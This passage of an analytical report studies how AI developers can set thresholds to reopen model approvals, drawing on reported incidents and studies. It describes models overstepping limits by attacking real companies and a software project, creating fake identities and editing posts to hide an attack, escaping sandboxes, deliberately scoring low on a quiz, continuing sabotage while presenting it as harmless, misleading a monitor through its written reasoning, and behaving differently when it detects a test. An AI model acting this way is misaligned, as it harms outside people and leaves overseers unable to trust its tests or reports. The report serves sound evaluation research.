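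If another testing company made the same configuration error and ran 1,000 such exercises with Mythos 5, the overall rate would predict about 0.000015 serious incidents, and the replica's rate would predict 820. The replica's rate may well be several times too high or too low, but the overall rate is millions of times too low for this purpose.

Dividing one rate by the other gives a rough idea of how rare the conditions were. If models failed 82% of the time under those conditions, seven incidents would mean that about nine runs had met them. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 failed in only 21% and 22% of their replica runs, and at those rates about 33 runs would have met the conditions. Either way, there were few incidents mainly because the models were rarely put in those conditions.

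Mythos 5 was an outlier. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%. The conditional rate is therefore useful for comparing versions, but the incident count isn't yet, because the newer models have had little chance to encounter the same error, and Anthropic now tries to prevent it.

### What the replica leaves uncertain

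Anthropic warns against reading too much into the absolute rates. The AI model that runs the replica tries to bring out bad behaviour, so it probably gets more of it than a fixed exercise would. It can also make the replica unconvincing. If a message from a supposed software maintainer reads as if a chatbot wrote it, the model being tested may correctly conclude that nobody will be hurt.

In every run where a model did severe harm, it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people it dealt with for bots or actors. The replica really was a simulation, so a high rate there could partly reflect the model correctly recognizing this, but Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion in the real incident, where it was false.

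Another difference works in the opposite direction. The replica's exercises had a stated scope, which the models broke, while the real prompts had none. A model that oversteps an explicit limit would presumably take the same actions at least as readily without one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives a figure from the real internet, though from a different set-up: Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. That is 21%, about a quarter of the replica's rate but far above one in 100 million.

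### Which part of the input mattered

Anthropic could also replay the real transcripts from just before a harmful step, change one detail, and see what the model did next. These experiments show what each failure depended on.

Opus 4.7 had realised that the company was real, but reasoned that it was part of the exercise because the test network could reach it and the names matched. When Anthropic replayed the attack unchanged, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of replays, mostly by reading pages and data. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The failure depended on whether the input included a sign that the model lacked permission.

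Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it was about to commit to the malicious package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. One line stating unambiguously that the server was live on the public internet stopped that route in every replay, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

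A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the most recent thing in the transcript, but in only 40% when three of the model's own steps came after it. In a long session, much of the input consists of what the model has already done, which makes the triggering conditions hard to sample. Opus 4.7 found the real company after more than 1,800 actions, so it would have appeared well-behaved in a test that ended at 1,000.

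The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it looked. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, half of all runs would have stopped after about 120 actions. If the model instead became less likely to stop the longer it continued, many runs would never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

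### Why four runs hit the same company

In four of the seven runs, Opus 4.7 did the same exercise, and each time it attacked the same real company, whose name was almost identical to that of the exercise's fictional target. All four runs had the same weights and open connection. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on its proper target for about 1,800 actions without success before it searched more widely and found the real company's website.

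So the four runs are closer to one observation about a particular exercise than to four independent pieces of evidence about how often Opus 4.7 attacks strangers. Similarly, a thousand sessions of one scenario may be worth little more than a single session. The runs do show that the failure repeats, which would be unlikely if the model had attacked the company through a rare accident of word choice.

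All seven runs also shared a coupling factor outside the model, because the same partner had built every exercise. Fixing the partner's network removes the connection these incidents needed, but it doesn't change how the models will behave if somebody else leaves a connection open.

### Would it happen in ordinary use?

Anthropic believes this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also points to safeguards that the tests lacked. Its hacking filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate check in its coding product, which reviews an agent's actions before they happen, would have stopped two of them but blocked only 7% of the research model's actions.

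The first part of this argument, about how often the triggering conditions arise, is plausible for these particular conditions, but the 481 million transcripts don't test it. The kinds of transcript Anthropic lists come from testing, training and agents' work, and it doesn't mention customers' sessions. Anthropic also says it doesn't know how often an impossible task or unclear permission comes up in deployment. Both seem common in office work, where an agent may find that the file it needs is in a colleague's account or that the server it has to update won't respond.

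Anthropic has some evidence on milder versions of this from ordinary tasks in software, data engineering and system maintenance that models could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. So the tendency isn't limited to hacking exercises, at least in Mythos 5. In another simulation, based on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, none of the released models attacked, but a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. A conditional rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured, and a model can score 82% under one set and zero under another.

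The count of seven is best treated as a minimum, because the search may have missed cases. A version of Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and Anthropic found that reasoning like Mythos 5's can mislead an AI reviewer. One of Anthropic's regular monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

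Nearly all the evidence about these four incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate all four. METR gets access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published a report on them as of early December 2026.

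### What the tests before release had missed

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 before releasing it. Only one was trained on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable. It behaved slightly worse in Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the range seen between earlier training runs, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake, and thinks this probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

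The tests that showed only a small difference had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no solution within its limits. Neither running those tests a thousand times more often nor forecasting from their worst results would have helped, because they contained no inputs of this kind. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its pre-release testing. It is still adapting its tests to cover sessions of thousands of steps and tasks that are impossible as set, and it thinks other gaps probably remain.

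## Strategic failure, where the system responds to being tested

When Anthropic learns of a situation that its tests missed, it can write a new exercise, but the exercise helps only if the model behaves in it as it would anywhere else. With a strategic failure, as with the driver who slows down only for speed cameras, it doesn't. Suppose a model fails with probability f₀ when it infers that someone is watching and f₁ when it infers that nobody is. Let s be the share of sessions in which it infers that nobody is watching. Then:

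failure rate = s × f₁ + (1 − s) × f₀

If f₁ and f₀ are equal, the same tasks produce the same failure rate in tests and in use. If f₁ is larger than f₀, the failure rate will be higher in use than in tests, because s is usually small in a test and large in use.

Software in about 11 million Volkswagen diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as steering and speed, and ran the exhaust controls fully only during those tests. On the road in the United States, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The software had no intentions of its own, although Volkswagen's engineers did. Researchers exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, without investigating anyone's motives.

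### Generals who send different messages

Engineers who design computer networks plan for several kinds of fault. In a crash fault, a computer stops, and the others can notice its silence and carry on without it. In a Byzantine fault, which is worse, a component can do anything, including giving different observers different information. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which several generals surrounding a city must agree by messenger whether to attack. Some of them are traitors, and a traitor may tell one general to attack and another to retreat.

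A model that behaves one way with testers and another with users has a Byzantine fault. The term does not imply intent. A damaged sensor that sends different readings to two computers causes the same problem as a component that deliberately deceives them, so engineers design for both in the same way.

Lamport and colleagues proved that, with ordinary unsigned messages, loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Tolerating one traitor therefore takes at least four generals. Four copies of one AI model wouldn't provide this protection, because if one copy would behave differently when it thought nobody was watching, the other three would too.

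### One line in a prompt

It can be hard to tell whether a failure is strategic or elicited, even with an experiment designed for the purpose. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the top stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the model cheated in 7% of runs. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

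The failure looks strategic if the model inferred from the line that someone would check its conduct. But the line might only have reminded the model to behave, as "please be careful" might, and the failure would then be elicited by prompts that lack a reminder. Both explanations fit the two percentages.

A tester could distinguish strategic failure from elicited failure by giving the model the same sign of a test in different forms. One version might put it in a file name, and another in the email address of the person setting the task. A third might urge good behaviour without suggesting a test. If the model cheated less with every sign of a test but not with the reminder to behave well, it would be acting on an inference that it was being observed. If only certain phrases reduced cheating, the failure would be elicited.

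peralice calls these findings tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice estimates that it exploits weak grading about as often as Claude Opus 5.5 does. The improvement seems to be mostly in tasks that look like traps, which favours the strategic explanation.

### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a clean test record on the odds between two explanations:

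odds after = odds before × P(clean record | first explanation) / P(clean record | second explanation)

Suppose model R fails at random once in 1,000 tests. Model S fails whenever it thinks nobody is watching, which happens in 1 test in 100,000, and never otherwise. Their chances of passing 10,000 independent tests are:

- Model R: 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045
- Model S: 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905

Dividing the second by the first shows that ten thousand clean tests favour model S over model R by about 20,000 to 1, which nearly rules out model R. A sound model that never fails would certainly have passed every test, so the clean record favours it over model S by only 1.1 to 1.

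Suppose a developer began by giving the three explanations these probabilities:

| Explanation | Before testing | After 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sound | 70% | 98.7% |
| It fails at random, once in 1,000 tests | 29% | 0.002% |
| It fails when it thinks nobody is watching | 1% | 1.3% |

The tests were worth running because they ruled out the most likely kind of fault. But this also made a strategic failure slightly more probable, since that fault was the main alternative. If model S thinks it is unobserved in half of its real sessions, it will fail in those sessions. The 3/n rule would still put the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at 3 in 10,000, which would be correct only for tests.

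Catching model S with 95% probability would take 300,000 tests. Catching a more perceptive successor that mistook only one test in 10 million for real use would take 30 million. Making the tests more convincing would help much more than running more of them. If model S mistook one test in ten for real use, about 30 tests would be enough.

### Models that reason about their graders

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers mostly measure it by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post by OpenAI, examines how reasoning about being tested developed in its model o3 during training that rewarded solving hard problems and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, o3 noted that it might be in such a test in 2% of its answers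 at the start and 20.6% later in training, though OpenAI hadn't trained it on tests of that kind. The figure stayed at zero on tests of ability.

OpenAI also measured a broader habit it calls metagaming, reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. In one example, the model's reasoning included the question of whether a hidden check would catch it changing its answers to a survey. Metagaming became more common on both alignment and ability tests. It also increased in a test where the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

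One experiment used a quiz in which o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. Over training, o3 reasoned more about being evaluated in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment. The finished o3 showed misaligned behaviour, such as deliberately scoring low, in 10.8% of runs of the quiz, up from 1.7% before safety training.

On a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, safety training cut o3's misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7% and its metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. o3 may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to leave its thoughts about the grader out of its written reasoning, and OpenAI could not yet tell which. If a model rarely mentions that it is being tested, that is therefore weak evidence that it has failed to recognise the test.

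Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in OpenAI's tests than in comparable situations in real use, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Adding a statement that the agent was under evaluation made no significant difference, but adding a correct or an incorrect statement of the test's purpose moved the results substantially, in opposite directions.

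This may explain some of Fable 5.2's behaviour, because the line peralice added revealed both that there was a test and that it was about conduct.

By December 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a report in The Decoder. To supplement its fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use and runs AI agents that look for misbehaviour.

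### Tests for sabotage

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether four Claude models would sabotage safety research while working for an AI company. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers 297 scenarios, some of which involved research that threatened the tested model's own continued operation. None of the models sabotaged the work unprompted.

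UK AISI then gave the models sessions in which another model had already begun the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, it discussed sabotage in its reasoning but presented the work as harmless in its output. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5% to 8%.

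All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from records of real use when UK AISI asked them to. If each scenario is counted once, the absence of sabotage in 297 scenarios puts the upper limit on its rate at about 1%, but only for sessions that a model would regard in the same way as the scenarios. A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider whether it is being tested while it works, so the result is still evidence about real use, though uncertain.

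### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, UK AISI was running a hacking exercise with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, which was normal practice at the time. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

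In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI's security staff discovered the run because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

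The 19 actions are far from independent, since most came from one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were not independent either. An agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. This mistake can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in runs that included the necessary instructions.

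Some of this looks strategic, especially the fake identities and the edited posts. But the model was hiding from the maintainer and the public, and UK AISI concluded that it did so to finish its task. UK AISI could not establish when the model understood that its actions were real.

### Replaying the attack with better information

In October, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on the same day. Anthropic examined the main Mythos 5 run in depth and also covered the model's other eight runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduced a set of replays, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes them in full.

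When a session grows too long for a model to handle, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. It described real people as "personas", so they reworded it neutrally. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from each edited summary, with an AI simulator standing in for the internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly whether the attack would do harm.

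With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions where they said, when asked, that the attack would hurt real people. This result depended partly on the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

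When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a trap, although many human programmers keep such files. Some answers cited the computer's clock showing 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They describe this as motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task.

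These results count against calling the attack itself strategic. The clarifications concerned whether the maintainer was real, not whether anyone was watching. Still, if Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the exercise was harmless, the clarifications should have stopped it. The attack looks more like an elicited failure, one that appears when the task is hard and a route is open.

Anthropic's earlier investigation of the same model did find that its behavior depended on whether it was observed, though only in its answers. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about one of the other real break-ins, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

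### Better training or better test detection

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises whose rules always prohibited attacking outsiders. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its output when it did not.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
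|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero on completed attacks, so a threshold on that measure would treat them alike. But Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was wrong or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical difficulties and might well attack in an easier setting.

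The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they suspected an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better test detection.

A model can look worse in a test if it suspects that the internet is fake, as may have happened in Anthropic's replica. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate could therefore be higher than it would be in a real exercise, though the attacks also broke the rules of the simulated exercise.

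UK AISI says only that it can't confidently explain why the newer models behaved better, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes it as disagreeing with Anthropic about the reason. Anthropic has some evidence that training caused the improvement. It found that biased reasoning had generally become rarer across its released models, and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning on an evaluation the model hadn't trained on. But a model might still recognise that evaluation as a test.

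Researchers could test directly why the newer models improved by running two versions of the same exercise, one more obviously a test than the other, and comparing the attack rates. If training explains the improvement, the newer models should refrain from attacking in both versions. Comparing runs in which a model voiced suspicion with runs in which it didn't would be easier, but the evidence would be weaker because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways.

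*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's published figures don't provide this comparison for its latest models. Anthropic uses tools that examine a model's internal signals, and an AI judge scores whether the model's sense of being tested shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, the judge found such a link in 43% of test transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The 43% figure doesn't distinguish trivial choices from a decision not to attack.

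### Whether a threshold needs a claim about intent

The recorded failures fit recklessness better than hidden aims. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete an exercise. In the UK incident, agents did leave help for one another and Mythos 5 concealed things from the maintainer, but all of this served the exercise. Nobody has shown that any of these models was holding back bad behaviour until it was unobserved. Even o3's low quiz scores occurred during a test, where testers could see them.

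A developer can set a threshold for review without settling why a model behaves differently when tested. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of sessions that mention a reviewer and in 20% of otherwise identical sessions that don't, its test results are misleading whether it is scheming, careless, or imitating people who behave better under supervision. The threshold could require a review whenever the two rates differ by more than a stated factor. The direction of the difference also matters, because OpenAI's six models did worse in tests than in use, and a gap like theirs would make the test results too pessimistic.

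A model's motive matters more when choosing a remedy. If a model is reckless, training it to respect limits may solve the problem, but if it behaves well only because it expects a check, training on every failure that testers catch may teach it to recognise checks better. OpenAI warns that training directly against metagaming could teach a model to avoid detection. The same risk applies after an approval is reopened, because the developer will judge the repair with more tests.

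Ideas about a model's aims also help testers decide where to look. A model that will do anything to finish a task is most dangerous when the task is impossible. If a model wants to avoid replacement, the greatest danger comes when it is working on its successor. UK AISI's sabotage scenarios included threats to the model's own operation for similar reasons. A wrong guess about motive would lead testers to look in the wrong place, but it wouldn't affect a threshold on the measured gap. Safety cases that argue a model can't scheme depend on claims about its abilities, which testers can also check without knowing what the model wants.

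### Replaying real traffic

A developer can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real sessions. The developer takes records of sessions with an earlier model, cuts each one off partway, and has the new model produce the next step. The user's request, the files and the mistakes are all genuine, so the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation, and has applied it to the internal use of Codex, its coding product.

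In the notation above, replay is meant to make s the same in testing as in use. A model that can't tell replays from real sessions has to behave the same way in both. Suppose a model fails whenever it thinks nobody is watching, which happens in 1 real session in 100. If replays preserve that share, 300 of them will probably catch a failure, and 10,000 without a failure would practically rule out such a model.

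The developer can check how convincing the replays are by comparing how often models voice suspicion in replays and in real traffic, where they also do so occasionally. OpenAI has reported that a model stated it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic (cited by Järviniemi and colleagues). In a separate sample of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns. If a model voices suspicion in 20% of replays and under 1% of real sessions, the replays are not yet convincing.

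Replay is easiest when testing a chatbot's next answer. An agent also runs commands, and the developer can't rerun one that deleted a customer's database. The test has to simulate the results instead, and a capable model can detect the simulation by looking for inconsistencies. Replaying a single step avoids most of this problem, but misses harm that takes hundreds of steps to develop. The earlier steps also come from an older model, so the new model might never have reached that situation, or might have reached a worse one that no record contains.

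Replays, like forecasts from past queries, don't cover new kinds of customers or attackers who adapt, and they can miss failures that occur only under rare conditions. Developers can pick out sessions with warnings, blocked permissions or impossible tasks and replay those more often, but they have to know which conditions to look for.

Outside checkers face a more basic difficulty because the developer holds the traffic. Some business customers also forbid developers to keep their data, so the sessions available for replay may leave out those customers' most sensitive work. A model that behaves differently depending on whether anyone keeps records could behave worst in the missing sessions.

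## Thresholds that count failures

A developer that records real sessions can count the failures in them and reopen an approval when the failure rate passes a limit, when reports rise sharply, or when a serious kind of failure happens for the first time.

### A limit on the failure rate

OpenAI has published the kind of figures needed to set a limit on failure rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using an AI model to grade responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 gave users information that its own reasoning had marked as untrue in 322 of every 100,000 responses. In another 207, it misstated or invented a tool's results, which OpenAI labels "lying about tools". That rate had been 65 for GPT-5.2.

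If OpenAI had set a limit of 100 per 100,000 on tool errors, GPT-5.2 would have passed and GPT-5.4 would have been at twice the limit. The lower rate comes from roughly 130 cases and the higher from about 1,450, so chance explains very little of the difference.

A limit on the failure rate applies to an average over the current mix of users and tasks. That suits common errors that nobody is trying to cause, but the average can change even when the model doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more from week to week while one version was in use than from one version to the next. OpenAI was also changing the standing instructions in those weeks, so some of the variation may come from those changes rather than from users. The rate would soon exceed a limit set just above its current level, for reasons unrelated to the model's weights.

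Rare disasters are a much bigger problem for a rate limit, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. FAA engineers count the smaller faults that could lead to a crash, so the agency can apply TARAM's guideline values to crashes that haven't happened. AI developers mostly lack such a count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

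### Two versions on the same conversations

Changes in traffic matter much less when a developer compares two versions on the same conversations. Williams and colleagues used deployment simulation, OpenAI's replay method, to predict GPT-5.4's rates from GPT-5.2's conversations, and compared the forecast with what happened in use. (They finished the forecast after the release, but before looking at the real rates.)

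| Failures per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Information the model's reasoning marked as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

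A rule requiring a review whenever a rate more than doubles would have flagged the tool errors from the forecast alone, but missed the calculator problem, where the forecast was 21 times too low. Across several GPT-5 releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

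Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that without these differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. So a comparison on the same traffic can catch a large change in ordinary errors, but a prediction of little or no change is weak reassurance until the simulation is closer to the product.

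### An alarm on rising reports

A trend alarm compares this month's reports with the usual number. Suppose a developer normally receives 4 reports a month of an agent deleting the wrong files, and starts a review if it receives 10 or more. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of exactly k reports in a month comes from the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!

The chance of 10 or more failures is about 0.8%. If nothing changes, the alarm will sound by mistake about once in ten years.

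Now suppose that each cause produces 5 reports, perhaps because a popular template triggers the same deletion for five customers. The average is still 4 reports a month, so there are 0.8 causes a month on average, and two causes are enough to set off the alarm:

P(2 or more causes) = 1 − e^(−0.8) × (1 + 0.8) ≈ 19%

The alarm now sounds by mistake about every five months. A quiet month also becomes far less reassuring.

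| | Independent reports | Five reports per cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average reports a month | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of 10 or more reports | 0.8% | 19% |
| Chance of no reports | 1.8% | 45% |
| Chance of no reports if the underlying rate has doubled | 0.03% | 20% |

If reports are independent, a month with no reports is about 55 times as likely under an unchanged rate as under a doubled one. If each cause produces five reports, it is only about twice as likely. As with the effective sample size of test sessions, five reports from one cause provide about as much evidence as one.

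The developer could raise the threshold to 20 reports, which would bring false alarms back to about 0.9% of months. But if the underlying rate doubled, the alarm would then sound in only 8% of months, compared with 28% for the original threshold when reports are independent. The developer would take about a year, on average, to detect the doubling.

Counting causes would be better than counting reports, but the number of causes is unknown until someone investigates. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had got worse, and they described very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes. One was a new standing instruction to keep answers short, which later testing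 linked to a 3% drop in quality. The changes reached different users at different times, so the decline was hard to tell from normal variation at first, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

There were three causes, regardless of how many people complained, and none was in the model's weights. An alarm on complaints would have correctly signaled a problem, but a developer that responded by re-examining the model itself would have looked in the wrong place.

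A trend alarm is most useful just after an update, when a new fault makes the count jump. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault partly through such a rise. The alarm can't detect a fault that has been present at the same level since release, because the count doesn't rise. It also has to account for exposure, since doubling a product's users will probably double its reports.

### One confirmed occurrence

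A developer can also decide in advance that one confirmed case of a serious failure will reopen the approval. One case shows that the failure can happen in real conditions. If the developer can reproduce it in one copy of the model, all copies share it, whereas the NRC can't assume that one generator's failure means the others will fail too.

How much a single failure matters depends on what the safety case claimed. If the case rests on the model being unable to do something, one confirmed instance of the model doing it refutes the case. But one failure in 100 million sessions is no reason to doubt a claim that the failure happens in fewer than one session in 10 million. A threshold that reopens approval after one failure has to be limited to failures that the safety case ruled out or that are serious enough for one to justify reopening approval. If it covered every harmful answer, it would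 reopen the approval of any popular product within days.

The event also has to be real. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious fault. If the model has the fault, at least one report of it will arrive in 95% of months. If it doesn't, at least one will still arrive in half of all months, because people misread outputs or forge screenshots. By Bayes' rule, a month with at least one report raises the probability of the fault from 5% to only about 9%.

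The developer then replays the reported session. Suppose the failure recurs 80% of the time if the fault exists and 1% of the time if it doesn't. The probability that the fault exists then rises to 89% if the failure recurs and falls to about 2% if it doesn't. The developer should therefore be required to try to reproduce the failure in any unconfirmed report, and a successful reproduction should reopen the approval.

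Not being able to reproduce a failure can mislead the developer, though, if they stop trying too early. If an input triggers the failure only once in 1,000 attempts, twenty replays will nearly always produce no failures. The developer needs about 3,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

A first occurrence in an unrealistic test is weaker evidence. Claude Mythos 5 correctly believed that Anthropic's replica was fake, so the harm it did there would, on its own, have justified little more than an investigation. The replica result became stronger evidence after the real break-ins, because the failure had recurred under controlled conditions and could no longer be dismissed as a freak event.

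In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model after a small number of incidents, instead of letting it continue until a failure rate could be estimated reliably. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), some employees had access to the model, which could work alone for very long periods. It got around restrictions on its working environment, and once published its work on a public site after being told to post it only in the company's chat. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from the incidents, retrained the model to keep following instructions in long sessions, and added a monitor that could stop a session.

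The developer still has to decide what counts as the same failure. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many. If the developer's classes are too narrow, nearly every event will be a first, but if they are too broad, a serious event can pass as a repeat of a minor one. For example, under a class called "deleting files", wiping a hospital database would count as a repeat of deleting someone's holiday photos. A recurrence after a correction should also count as a new first occurrence, because it shows that the correction did not work.

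### Checking that a correction worked

Counting works well for checking a correction because the developer already knows which conditions to reproduce. Suppose a failure occurred in half of all replays before the correction and in none of 60 replays afterwards. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate under those conditions is now 5%. If those conditions arise in one live session in 10 million, the developer would need about 600 million sessions of ordinary use to get the same assurance.

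OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gave no counts. It also noted that the model doesn't always repeat the original action in a replay, so a clean replay may be partly due to luck or an imperfect reconstruction. Repeating each case many times reduces the effect of luck, but only testing new cases of the same kind can show whether the correction works beyond the examples that prompted it.

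### Failures that nobody notices

All of these thresholds depend on somebody noticing the failure. According to 2025 research by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services before any automated monitor did, and that figure excludes incidents nobody caught.

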